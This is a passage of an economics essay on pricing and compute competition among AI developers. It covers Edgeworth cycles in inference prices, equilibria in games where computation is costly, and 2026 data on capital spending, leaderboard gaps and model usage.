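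In the mixed equilibrium, every price a provider uses must earn the same on average. A provider that charges the highest price in the range is almost certain to be the dearer one, so that price must be the best one for the leftover customers. This is 0.25, the value that maximises *p*(0.5 − *p*), and it earns 0.0625. A provider that charges the lowest price is almost certain to be the cheaper one and sells its full 0.5 units. To earn 0.0625 as well, it must charge 0.125. Between these limits, the probability that a provider charges *p* or less is

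*F(p) = (p/2 − 1/16)/p²*.

Half of the prices are below 0.146, so low prices are more common than high ones.

The same method works for other capacities. The only positive price that could be stable is 1 − 2*k*, at which both providers sell exactly what they can serve. *Existence of equilibria in quantum Bertrand-Edgeworth duopoly game* (2010) states this result for the classical model before turning to a quantum variant. Cutting the price wouldn't increase a provider's sales, because both providers are full. Raising it wouldn't increase profit if the best price for the leftover customers, (1 − *k*)/2, is no higher than 1 − 2*k*, which holds when *k* is at most one third. When *k* is at least 1, either provider could serve everybody at a price of zero, so a provider charging more would have no customers and zero is stable.

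| Capacity of each provider | Equilibrium price | Profit of each provider |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| One third | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.40 | Random, 0.225 to 0.30 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 | Random, 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 0.80 | Random, 0.013 to 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 |

The price is stable if capacity is scarce or there is enough for everyone, and unstable in between. Electricity markets can behave the same way. The model in *Price and capacity competition in balancing markets with energy storage* (2015) always has a mixed equilibrium. This reduces to fixed prices in two extreme cases, when firms undercut each other to zero and when they charge the maximum because they are sure to sell all their capacity.

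### Edgeworth cycles

Real providers can see a rival's price and respond to it, rather than drawing their own from a formula. Suppose the two providers, A and B, each have a capacity of 0.5 and take turns setting prices in steps of 0.01. A starts at 0.25, B charges 0.24, A charges 0.23, and so on down to 0.13. Cutting to 0.12 would then earn B 0.060, while going back to 0.25 and serving only the leftover customers would earn it 0.0625. B therefore raises its price, and the undercutting starts again.

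This pattern of many small cuts followed by one large increase is an Edgeworth cycle. Economists have reported such cycles in petrol prices in many countries. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that such a cycle can arise in a Markov perfect equilibrium. The rules the firms follow are then stable, even though the price never settles.

Cycles don't prove that capacity is limited, either. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) let language models set prices in simulated markets where the cheapest seller wins all the customers. When two differently configured agents competed, one often set a high price and the other regularly undercut it. The first sometimes cut its price briefly to win sales, or reset it to the maximum. These patterns came from the agents' memory and the information each had about its rival. If AI providers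 hand their pricing to such agents, prices could keep moving even when chips are plentiful.

### Moving chips between training and serving

A developer can change its serving capacity without buying anything, by moving chips into or out of training. Suppose each provider can serve 0.5 and moves a third of its serving chips to training. Each provider's serving capacity falls to one third, and the market has a stable price of 0.333. Each provider's profit from serving rises from 0.063 to 0.111 because the price is so much higher. But if each provider can serve 1.2 and moves half of its serving chips to training, capacity falls to 0.6 each, and random prices between 0.067 and 0.20 replace the stable price of zero.

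One provider usually can't stabilise the market alone. A stable positive price requires twice the larger capacity plus the smaller one to be at most 1, so if B keeps 0.5 for serving, A would have to stop serving altogether. A still gains by cutting its capacity from 0.5 to one third, because B then competes less aggressively and A's serving profit rises to 0.074.

B's profit rises to 0.111, and it would be the same with any serving capacity from one third upwards, because B earns it by selling to the customers A can't serve and one third is enough to serve them. B can therefore move the rest of its capacity to training without losing profit. Both providers then have a serving capacity of one third, and the price is stable. In the Blotto example, a developer with 6 units against 5 wins 29 more contests per 100 than it loses, so developers have a reason to want those chips for training.

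The market can become unstable again when a training run ends. Suppose each of two providers has enough chips to serve 0.55, and training uses 0.25 of this capacity, leaving 0.30 for serving. While both are training, the price is stable at 0.40. If both then return the chips to serving, prices vary between 0.09 and 0.225. A provider could avoid this by starting another run or keeping the chips for research.

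If a provider can't commit its chips to training, and so can move them back to serving after posting a price, it can serve up to its whole stock, but it gives up the training value of each unit it serves. With a stock of 0.5 and a training value of 0.25 per unit, there is again no stable price, though the training value raises the whole range of prices, which runs from 0.28 to 0.375.

### Capacity chosen with foresight

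The standard reply to Edgeworth is that firms choose their capacity, so they can avoid the unstable range. *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) studies two firms that choose how much to produce, see each other's choices and then compete on price. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium outcome is the same as in Antoine Augustin Cournot's model, where firms choose quantities and the market sets the price.

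In the example, this outcome is that A and B each build a capacity of one third and charge 0.333, even if capacity is free. If B has one third and A builds more, prices become unstable, and A still earns 0.111 from the customers B can't serve. If A builds less, it earns less than 0.111. If capacity costs 0.1 per unit, each builds 0.3, and the price is stable at 0.40. *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (Yin and Ng, 1997) reaches a similar result for two firms whose products differ.

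The argument depends on which customers the cheaper provider serves when it can't serve everyone. If it accepts customers at random instead of first serving those willing to pay the most, some people who would pay a high price are left over, so the other provider gains more from raising its price. With capacities of one third, a provider that raises its price from 0.333 to 0.5 increases its profit from 0.111 to 0.125. A stable positive price now requires capacities of at most a quarter, so capacities of one third, which seemed small enough before, are too large.

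Inference providers ration capacity only partly by willingness to pay. Limits on how many requests each customer can send don't favour those who would pay most, but providers also sell better access. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) lists a "Priority Tier" at AWS Bedrock and reserved throughput at Google Vertex AI and Azure OpenAI. The more providers sort customers by what they will pay, the closer the market comes to efficient rationing.

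### Ordering chips before demand is known

Developers order chips and data centres years before they know how many customers they will have. Suppose total demand at price *p* will be either 1.5(1 − *p*) or 0.5(1 − *p*), with equal probability. Two providers choose their capacities before they know which, at a cost of 0.1 per unit, and set prices afterwards. Average demand is 1 − *p*, as it was when each provider built 0.3 and the price was stable.

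The two providers now have no pure equilibrium in which they build the same amount. If both build the same capacity, and it is worth paying for in a boom, a slump would put the market in the unstable range. In that range, a provider gains by being slightly smaller than its rival but doesn't lose by being slightly larger. So even when a possible boom gives neither provider a reason to build more, the possible slump gives each a reason to build less.

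The model has an equilibrium in which one provider builds a capacity of about 0.45 and the other about 0.31. The price is stable at about 0.50 when demand is high, but varies between about 0.04 and 0.19 when demand is low. The two providers are identical, so nothing in the model determines which one becomes larger. Foresight therefore leads to definite capacities in this example, but it doesn't keep the price stable when demand is low.

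When sellers post prices before they know demand, there may be no stable price. Suppose two sellers each have one unit that is about to expire, and every buyer will pay up to 1. If exactly one buyer is sure to come, the sellers undercut each other to zero. If two are sure to come, both charge 1. Both outcomes are stable. But if one or two buyers are equally likely, a seller can charge 1 and earn 0.5 on average, by selling only when two come, or undercut its rival and sell for certain. No fixed price is then stable, and both sellers choose prices at random between 0.5 and 1. *Subgame perfect Nash equilibrium for dynamic pricing competition with finite planning horizon* (Fadavi, 2022) finds a unique mixed equilibrium for two such sellers over several periods when the number of buyers is uncertain.

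Serving capacity expires in the same way, because nobody can store an unused hour of chip time. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) notes that major providers offer discounts on work that can wait, which lets demand move to periods with spare capacity. This may reduce the pressure to undercut, since a provider can fill idle chips at night without lowering its price for urgent requests. The discounts help with daily peaks, but they can't make up for several years of building more capacity than customers turn out to want.

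### Models that customers don't treat as identical

Edgeworth's instability starts from a jump, because a tiny price cut wins every customer the provider has room for. If customers have their own preferences among models, a small cut wins only a few more. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, use a logit rule, like the one in Gan's race, to divide customers between providers. More capable and cheaper models get larger shares, but no provider gets everyone. Serving costs also rise steeply as a provider approaches its capacity. The price that maximises provider *i*'s profit satisfies

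*pᵢ = c + κ/(1 − uᵢ) + 1/(1 − sᵢ)*,

where *c* is the basic running cost, *uᵢ* is the share of its capacity in use, κ measures the cost of congestion and *sᵢ* is its market share. If κ is 0.1, the congestion term is 0.2 when half the capacity is in use and 1.0 when 90% is. The last term is the provider's markup, which is 2 for two equal providers.

The formula assumes that total demand is fixed, and in that case its price is stable. As a provider's market share grows, each further increase adds less revenue and its serving cost rises, so its profit has a single peak. If equal providers all charge the formula's price and can together serve everyone, none can increase its profit by changing its own price.

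This stability comes partly from the model's assumption that a full provider's price rises until demand fits its capacity, so it never turns customers away. In Edgeworth's market, the more expensive provider gets its sales from customers its rival turned away. Developers whose AI models differ but who keep prices fixed and refuse requests at busy times fall between these two cases. The result also depends on how strongly customers prefer one AI model over another. If they would switch for a tiny saving, the market again resembles the one with identical models.

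The amount of compute per answer can also stabilize. In *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), providers choose how much computation their models use for each query. The market has a pure equilibrium, and under natural assumptions providers reach it in finite time. But users pay for the extra computation, so providers are mainly choosing the quality and price of their answers. The result is weaker evidence about a provider that must take chips from its own training runs to answer queries.

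### What inference prices show

Providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 prices from major providers, spanning 2020 to March 2026, and fitted a steady percentage decline to each of three price tiers.

| Tier | Price per million input tokens | Time for the price to halve | Variation the trend explains |
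|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Below $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Above $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

Prices fell for cheap and mid-priced models, while flagship prices followed no steady trend. In one series that Du gives, the price fell from $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $10 for GPT-4 Turbo, $5 for GPT-4o and $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. An Edgeworth cycle would also need price increases, and this series has none.

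The closest thing to an undercutting phase came in 2024. Du finds a break in the price trend in May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and the Chinese developer DeepSeek entered at $0.14. OpenAI followed with GPT-4o mini at $0.15. Du interprets this as the start of a decline driven by competition. But costs were also falling, and Du attributes nearly all of that reduction to better software and model design. Falling costs allow prices to keep falling without reaching the point where a provider would rather raise them.

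Prices for models that reason at length did fall and then rise relative to those of other models. They were 83 times as high in the third quarter of 2024, about half as high in the first quarter of 2025, and 23 times as high in the next quarter. The low figure reflects the arrival of DeepSeek-R1 at $0.55, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. This looks like a change in which models were on sale, whereas in an Edgeworth cycle the same sellers cut and then raise the price of the same product.

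I read these data as evidence against large, regular cycles in list prices, but they can't rule out smaller ones. Most of the records are for different models, so they show little about how one model's price changed. The tiers are also defined by price, so a flagship model priced below $5 leaves its tier. A provider short of chips may also tighten usage limits or slow its service, and neither change appears in a price list. A better test would follow the price, speed and limits of a single open-weight model that several providers host, because customers have little reason to prefer one provider's copy to another's.

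## The case that no equilibrium exists at all: when computation is part of the strategy

In the models so far, developers choose how much compute to use, but making and carrying out that choice takes no time or money. Computer scientists have also studied games in which each player chooses a program, and running the program uses up time or money. Such a game can lack an equilibrium even if it has only three moves, because Nash's theorem relies on players being able to randomise, and randomising now uses up time or money too. Such a game can also lack an equilibrium when a program with more running time always beats one with less. How much of this applies to AI developers depends on how much time or money they need to randomise and on what limits their running time.

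### Paying to decide

Suppose a player receives a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and declining pays $1. In ordinary game theory, the best strategy is to give the correct answer, however long the number is. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, point out that for a long enough number the computing would cost more than the extra $1, so most people would decline.

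In their framework, each player chooses a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer program. A player's payoff depends on the moves the programs make and on how complex the programs are to run, measured for example by time or memory. An equilibrium therefore consists of programs, one for each player.

Deducting computation from players' payoffs can create equilibria as well as destroy them. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma 50 times. Each gets 3 per round if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, and a player that defects alone gets 5 while the other gets −5. Without a deduction for computation, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. Now suppose both play "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player would gain most by switching to a program that defects only in the last round, but that program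 needs memory to count the rounds. If each round is worth 10% less than the one before, the switch gains only about 0.01 before any deduction for memory. A deduction slightly larger than that is enough to make tit for tat an equilibrium.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a charge for randomising

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass set the payoffs at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, then subtract 1 for running a program that makes a fixed move and 2 for running one that randomises. A player can't avoid the larger deduction by tossing a coin to choose between programs, because the coin toss counts as part of the program.

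This game has no equilibrium. If player A randomises, its expected result is an average of the results from the three fixed moves, so at least one fixed move does as well. Playing that move also avoids the penalty of 1 for randomising, so A would switch to it. The same is true of player B. Both players would therefore have to play fixed moves in an equilibrium, but then at least one of them ties or loses and would do better by switching to the move that beats the other's.

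The argument works for any extra penalty on randomising, however small, but the size of the penalty matters for a forecast. If the extra penalty is 0.01 and both players choose evenly among the three moves, neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching to a fixed move, so their strategies form an approximate equilibrium with an ε of 0.01. For any extra penalty up to 1, the smallest ε that works equals that penalty.

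In another version, randomizing carries no direct penalty, but every step a program takes after its first 10,000 reduces the player's payoff. A program that tosses fair coins for a limited time can't produce a probability of exactly one third, because every probability it produces is a whole number divided by a power of two. It could keep tossing until it got an even three-way choice, but it would sometimes run past 10,000 steps. A fixed move never incurs the penalty, so again there is no exact equilibrium. There is an extremely close approximate equilibrium, in which the player tosses coins within the 10,000 steps and plays rock in the rare case that the choice is still unsettled.

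Halpern and Pass also prove that if randomising takes no computation and the players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs, an equilibrium exists however much computation those programs need. The probabilities and payoffs must be computable. They add that randomising in effect takes no computation if, as Robert Aumann proposed, each player makes a definite choice that only its rivals are unsure about.

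### Puzzles that more time can solve

Halpern and colleagues found another reason an equilibrium can fail to exist, which does not involve randomising. They study a sequence of games numbered by *n*, with harder problems as *n* grows. Each player chooses one program to play all the games. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Any fixed power is allowed, such as *n²* or *n¹⁰⁰*.

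The games use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, because it is quick and nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Each puzzle is the output of a one-way function, and solving it means finding an input that produces it.

In game *n*, each player gets about log₂ *n* puzzles and earns 1 for each one it solves. The hidden input to puzzle *i* is *i* log₂ *n* bits long, so trying every possibility takes about *nⁱ* tries. For *n* = 1,024, the first puzzle's input has 10 bits, and finding it this way takes up to about a thousand tries. The second puzzle takes up to about a million, the third a billion and the fourth a trillion.

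Halpern and colleagues assume that some one-way function is very hard to invert. On inputs of *k* bits, any program that takes at most 2^(k/30) steps must succeed with probability below 1/2^(k/10), except perhaps for finitely many values of *k*. With 300 bits, for example, a program that takes 1,024 steps would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Their assumption follows from one that Hoeteck Wee made about one-way functions in 2005. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although much of cryptography depends on them.

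Suppose two programs form an equilibrium and both take at most *n²* steps. The assumption covers attacks on puzzle *i* that take up to *n^(i/30)* steps, which from puzzle 120 onwards is at least *n⁴*, far more than either program uses. If either program solved such a puzzle too often, it could be used to reverse the one-way function. Someone with a single puzzle could make up the rest of the list, run the program on the full list and read off the answer. This would contradict the assumption, so for large *n* each program almost certainly solves fewer than 120 puzzles.

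A player can therefore do better with a program that tries every input to the first 121 puzzles. This takes roughly *n¹²²* steps, which is still polynomial time, and gains at least 1 with near certainty. The same argument works for any power of *n*, so no pair of programs is an equilibrium. A player can gain 2, 3 or any larger amount by solving more puzzles, so there is no approximate equilibrium for any ε either. The game resembles the largest-integer game, except that players compete on running time instead of the size of a number.

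Halpern and colleagues exclude a trivial reason for the failure. A player trying to break a code can always gain a little by making one more guess, so it never has an exact best response, just as there was no best amount of compute below the regulator's threshold. They therefore ignore gains that shrink faster than one divided by any power of *n*, but the gain in the puzzle game is far too large to be excluded this way.

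The proof has little bearing on races of realistic size. The list contains 121 puzzles only if *n* is above 2¹²⁰, and *n¹²²* then has more than 4,400 digits. The jump is this large because the proof uses a cautious assumption about hardness. If trying every input were the best possible attack, a player could solve one more puzzle with about *n* times as many steps.

### A fixed number of steps

In the next game, players A and B each have a program that can take at most T steps, where T is more than 2. They first play matching pennies, in which each program prints one bit and A wins if the bits match. Each program then prints as many characters as it can with its remaining steps, and the one that prints more wins a bonus. Halpern and colleagues describe the game as zero-sum, so we can score each part as 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for a tie. Printing a character and generating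 a random bit each take one step.

Suppose T is 5. A program that prints a fixed bit uses one step and has four left for characters. A program that first tosses a fair coin has three left. The table shows the outcomes when each player does one or the other and then uses all its remaining steps.

| A's bit | B's bit | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff | Best departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
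| Fixed | Fixed | 1 or −1 | −1 or 1 | The loser changes its bit and gains 2 |
| Random | Fixed | −1 | 1 | A matches B's bit and gains 2 |
| Fixed | Random | 1 | −1 | B prints the opposite of A's bit and gains 2 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 0 | Either player fixes its bit and gains 1 |

Biased coins don't help, because some fixed bit always does at least as well in matching pennies and leaves the player an extra step. Wasting steps doesn't help either. At least one player can always gain at least 1 by changing strategy, so the game has no approximate equilibrium for any ε below 1.

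Nash's theorem does not apply here, even though the players have limited time and can be limited to finitely many programs, because it requires that a random blend of two best responses also be a best response. If B tosses a fair coin, A has two best responses, each with an expected payoff of 1: print 0 and then four characters, or print 1 and then four characters. An even blend of the two would also have an expected payoff of 1, but no program can carry it out in five steps. The nearest one tosses a coin and prints three characters, for an expected payoff of 0. If the players could toss a coin before the five steps began, they could use the blend and the game would have an equilibrium.

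### Payoffs that shrink with time

In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) object to fixed time limits because a player with 100 seconds to solve a problem that takes 101 fails completely. They instead multiply a player's payoff by (1 − δ)ᵗ, where *t* is the number of steps its program takes and δ is a small discount rate. A faster computer takes more steps per second, so its owner has a lower δ. If payoffs halve every second, a computer that takes a million steps per second has a δ of about one millionth.

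They prove that any game with bounded payoffs then has an approximate equilibrium, as long as the possible moves can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. With two players, neither can gain more than the sum of their discount rates by changing strategy. The proof cuts programs off after a very large number of steps, when almost none of the payoff is left. Only finitely many programs then matter, so Nash's theorem applies.

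The result covers the largest-integer game. Suppose the prize is 100, a tie splits it, and each digit takes one step of computation, which reduces whatever the player wins by 1%. If both players write ten nines, each gets about 45, but a player who added one more digit would win the whole prize and keep about 90. If both write 1,000 nines, each gets about 0.002 and could gain only about 0.002 more by adding a digit. Neither has much reason to change its plan, but they have used up almost the entire prize. As the reduction per step shrinks, players can write longer numbers before it matters, but Fortnow and Santhanam find that their equilibrium payoffs still fall to zero. If one player has a large enough advantage in computing power, there are also equilibria in which that player wins.

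In this theorem, players can choose among programs at random without penalty, so it addresses the arms race but not the problem of randomising that carries a penalty. A further theorem addresses both problems for games whose payoffs a computer can calculate. It gives a single pair of programs that do their own randomising, and the gain from switching to any other fixed program disappears as the discount rates approach zero.

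Discounting also gives a sensible answer in a game where one player names a whole number and the other tries to factor it. In ordinary game theory, the second player always wins, because every number has a factorisation and computing it doesn't lower the player's payoff. With discounting, if factoring is hard enough, there is an equilibrium in which the first player names a long random number and the second gives up immediately.

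The method fails if payoffs have no upper bound. Suppose a player that names the number *i* gets 2ⁱ before discounting. Writing an extra digit loses a small fraction of the payoff to discounting but allows a number about ten times as large. The player therefore always gains by writing another digit, so not even an approximate equilibrium exists.

### What a common limit changes

The puzzle game needs an unusual kind of time limit. Each program's running time must be bounded by some power of *n*, but no single power bounds every permitted program. A later version of the paper, *On the existence of Nash Equilibrium in games with resource-bounded players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2019), proves that an approximate equilibrium always exists if players can use any program. In the puzzle game without time limits, both players solve every puzzle.

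Placing the same limit on both players also restores an equilibrium. Suppose the list is the one for *n* = 1,024, trying every input is the best attack, and each player has two billion tries. Each can solve the first three puzzles and use its remaining tries on the fourth, which it has less than a 0.1% chance of solving. A player's gain from solving puzzles doesn't depend on how many its rival solves, so this is a best response to anything the rival does. With two trillion tries each, both players solve four puzzles.

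A price on computing has a similar effect. Suppose each try costs one hundred-millionth of what a puzzle is worth. On average, solving the second puzzle then costs about 0.005 times a puzzle's value, and solving the third costs about 5 times its value. Both players therefore stop after two, even though nothing prevents them from continuing.

The players in the printing game do share a limit, but the game depends on a large bonus for one spare step. With a bonus of 0.001 instead of 1, there is still no exact equilibrium, but if both players toss fair coins and use all their steps, neither can gain more than 0.001 by changing its program. The bonus also jumps as soon as a player prints one extra character, much as the prize does in an all-pay contest.

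Without that jump, the gain from deviating shrinks as compute budgets grow. Suppose two players share a bonus of 1 in proportion to the characters they print. With five steps each, a player that stops tossing a coin prints four characters to its opponent's three and raises its share from 0.5 to 0.571. With a million steps each, the same change raises its share by 0.00000025.

### How much randomness players need

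A race with many rounds may require many random choices, so the resources they use in total could matter even if each choice uses little. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, study *n* rounds of matching pennies in which the players have a limited number of coin tosses. The exact equilibrium requires *n* tosses per player. For any γ between 0 and 1, there is an approximate equilibrium with an ε of γ if and only if both players have at least (1 − γ)*n* tosses. For example, if each player has 90 tosses for 100 rounds, it has to make ten predictable choices, and its rival can gain an average of 0.1 per round by exploiting them. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that the randomness an equilibrium requires also grows in proportion to the number of rounds in other repeated two-player zero-sum games.

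These requirements assume that a player can detect any pattern in its rival's choices. If computing power is limited, a player can use a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random string into a much longer sequence that looks random to anyone without the computing power to find its pattern. Budinich and Fortnow show that for players who run in polynomial time and have far fewer than *n* tosses, approximate equilibria can exist if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions, which rule out an equilibrium in the puzzle game, therefore make one possible here. Under further assumptions, a player with more computing time than its rival needs a number of tosses that grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

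Halpern and Pass give an example based on tennis, where a server tries to be unpredictable. They cite Mark Walker and John Wooders, who found that professional players switch sides too often for their serves to be random. If finding the pattern takes effort and brings little advantage, there is an equilibrium in which the server randomizes imperfectly and the receiver doesn't try to predict the serves.

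### How much carries over to AI developers

Halpern and colleagues suggest that competition for faster algorithms and more running time could become a "computational arms race" with no equilibrium. They mention artificial intelligence and algorithmic trading among the fields where firms compete this way, but their main examples are cryptography and Bitcoin, whose miners earn money by solving puzzles. The later version adds generative adversarial networks, a machine-learning method in which two neural networks train against each other. Neither version models AI developers that divide chips among research, training and customers.

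In the puzzle game, each further puzzle takes *n* times as much computing as the last, much as AI developers usually have to multiply their compute for each further step in capability. This never discourages players in the game, because running time is free and unlimited. Developers, however, have to buy their chips and can use only so many in a given period. A model that includes these limits is one of the spending contests described earlier, which may or may not have a stable level of spending.

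Budgets grow from year to year, so one could treat a program in the puzzle game as a rule for how fast a developer's compute should grow. The theorem would then apply only if chip factories, electricity supply and investors never held any developer back. The game assumes that a developer can always beat such a rule with a faster-growing one, but in practice these limits can prevent a developer from carrying out the faster rule.

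The compute needed to randomise matters even less for a large developer, because a few random bits can settle which research direction it pursues, and generating them takes a negligible share of its compute. It can also randomise before it starts work, so it needs to prepare only the direction it has chosen. But if rivals can watch the preparations and respond in time, the developer might have to keep both directions open, which could take substantial resources. As in the rock-paper-scissors example, if both developers stay unpredictable and this lowers each one's payoff by 5% of the value of a win, neither can gain more than that 5% by committing openly to one direction.

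A developer may not pursue a gain that small, because changing direction means abandoning some of its work. Halpern and Pass show that if changing programs lowers a player's payoff by slightly more than ε, an approximate equilibrium becomes an exact one. This argument needs evidence of how much developers actually lose by switching, because, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge, almost any set of plans can be an equilibrium if the model assumes a large enough loss.

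Both approaches also simplify the penalty for computing. Fortnow and Santhanam penalize a player for running time but not directly for the size of its program. In the factoring game, the second player could therefore store an enormous table of numbers and their factors, then look up the answer quickly. An AI developer pays for the computing used both to build its model (training) and to run it (inference).

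Halpern and Pass assume that players know how much computation every program needs and can find the best one without using any computation. Developers have to use part of their research compute to find out which methods work and how much compute those methods need. A race could therefore have an equilibrium that no developer can find.

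## Which model fits: evidence on budgets, rewards and behaviour

The models described so far reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about developers. They differ on whether a developer has fixed compute or can buy more, whether a small lead earns a small reward or the whole prize, and whether a developer can respond when a rival holds back. Almost all of them assume that developers find an equilibrium if one exists. Data from 2026 bear on each of these assumptions.

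### Budgets over one year and over two

Developers own some of their compute and rent the rest, and much of it comes from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks what these four companies spend on lasting assets such as chips and data centres. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The table shows how their spending plans for 2026 changed during the year, in billions of dollars.

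| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Spending plans grew by about an eighth between January and July and then hardly changed. Microsoft cut its plan by 3% in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity. This is the clearest sign in these figures that supply, rather than money, can limit spending within the year. The cut was small, but the other plans may already allow for shortages, since a company has little reason to announce spending on capacity that its suppliers can't deliver. Part of the growth may also come from higher chip prices, in which case compute grew by less than spending.

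Over two years or more, companies can pay suppliers to build more. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that haven't started. The total is more than five times what it plans to spend in 2026. Meta will pay a fifth of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, then lease them from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the largest data-centre operators, which would leave them with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion.

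Funding is also limited. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the last twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. Together with the software company Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's owner, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in late October. So far, investors' doubts have made money more expensive to raise, but the companies have kept their spending plans. The plans for 2027 depend much more on lenders than those for 2026 did.

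Within a year, total compute is close to fixed, and a developer mainly decides how to divide it. Over two years, developers can also change the total, so the spending contests become relevant. A race that is stable within a year can therefore become unstable over two. In the earlier contest with steepness 8, if a chip shortage limits each developer's spending to 0.4 of the prize, both spending that much is stable. If new factories and loans raise the limit to 0.6, no fixed level of spending is stable.

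Long commitments, however, make the unstable contest a poorer fit. Its spending cycle depends on a developer cutting spending to zero when it falls too far behind, which a company with a trillion dollars of obligations can't do. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest went on data centres, which last between seven and forty. Rivals therefore know the chips will still be there next year. So the unstable contest probably describes decisions about the next data centre better than it describes a company's whole stock of compute.

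None of these figures is a single developer's compute budget. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of their capacity, and Google also sells systems built on its own AI chips. A developer that rents can gain or lose compute when a supplier shifts capacity between customers, even if total capacity doesn't change.

According to LaC News24, United States rules ban direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but don't stop those companies from using such chips remotely. Remote access resembles the option to rent extra compute at a higher price, which restored an exact equilibrium in the all-pay contest.

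### A crowded frontier

Raman and colleagues, who proved the existence theorem for leaderboard contests, also studied how close real competitors are, using ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations on the LM Arena leaderboard. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model 100 points ahead of another wins 64% of their comparisons.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. If the gap to the 10th started at 100 points, the leader's win rate against the 10th model would have dropped from 64% to 57%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding isn't only the result of a few developers releasing many models.

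Developers also tend to improve more in categories where they are further behind. Raman and colleagues studied 12 developers with enough releases, comparing each new model's improvement in a category, such as coding or mathematics, with the developer's previous gap to its best rival. A gap that was 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, a catch-up coefficient of 0.48. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers, and tests suggest that noisy ratings alone don't explain it.

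Rewards can be steep even when no developer has pulled far ahead, because steepness depends on how much a lead is worth, not on how large it is. A crowded market therefore doesn't show that rewards are gradual. In the all-pay contest with a common cap of 4, the developers finished exactly level, yet the smallest lead would have won everything. Under a logistic rule, an extra step in capability is also worth most when rivals are level, so crowding can increase the temptation to leapfrog.

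Usage data are more informative. Raman and colleagues measured how widely traffic is spread on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. They used an "effective number", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 70% and the others 10% each, they count as about 1.9. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number rose 2.4-fold for models and 2.7-fold for developers. If every customer always chose the top-rated model, both numbers would have stayed near 1.

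This is evidence against the most extreme kind of contest, at least among OpenRouter's customers, who can switch between models unusually easily and sometimes have the service pick a model for them. The leader's advantage is still visible, since models rated within 150 points of the leader account for 70% of the traffic that the study could match to ratings. Someone who used only the leaderboard might underestimate how much customers care about price, speed or a particular skill.

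Revenue shows a similar pattern. According to The Business Times, sales at Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, grew 48% in the third quarter, while Google's cloud sales more than doubled. Neither company's sales fell as the other's grew. However, these divisions sell much besides AI models, and in a market growing this fast, a company can lose a large share of customers and still increase its sales.

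Shortages could also make a steep market look gradual. In the Edgeworth example, the cheaper provider filled up and the customers it turned away went to its rival. Similarly, if everyone prefers one model but its developer has too few chips to serve them all, the second-best model will sell well too. Microsoft's late deliveries suggest capacity was short in 2026. A better test would be whether customers move to the leading model when its developer has chips to spare.

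Developers may care more about a future prize than about today's customers. In Gan's race, the commercial prize comes only at the end of the takeoff period, and a developer could expect it to depend far more sharply on who is ahead than rewards do in the present market. A developer might also spend heavily just to protect what it has. The Business Times reports that Google put more AI into its search engine to keep up with chatbots, and that the feature's popularity made search less profitable. A company in that position has a lot to lose from falling behind, but this example doesn't show whether it would lose everything at once or a little at a time.

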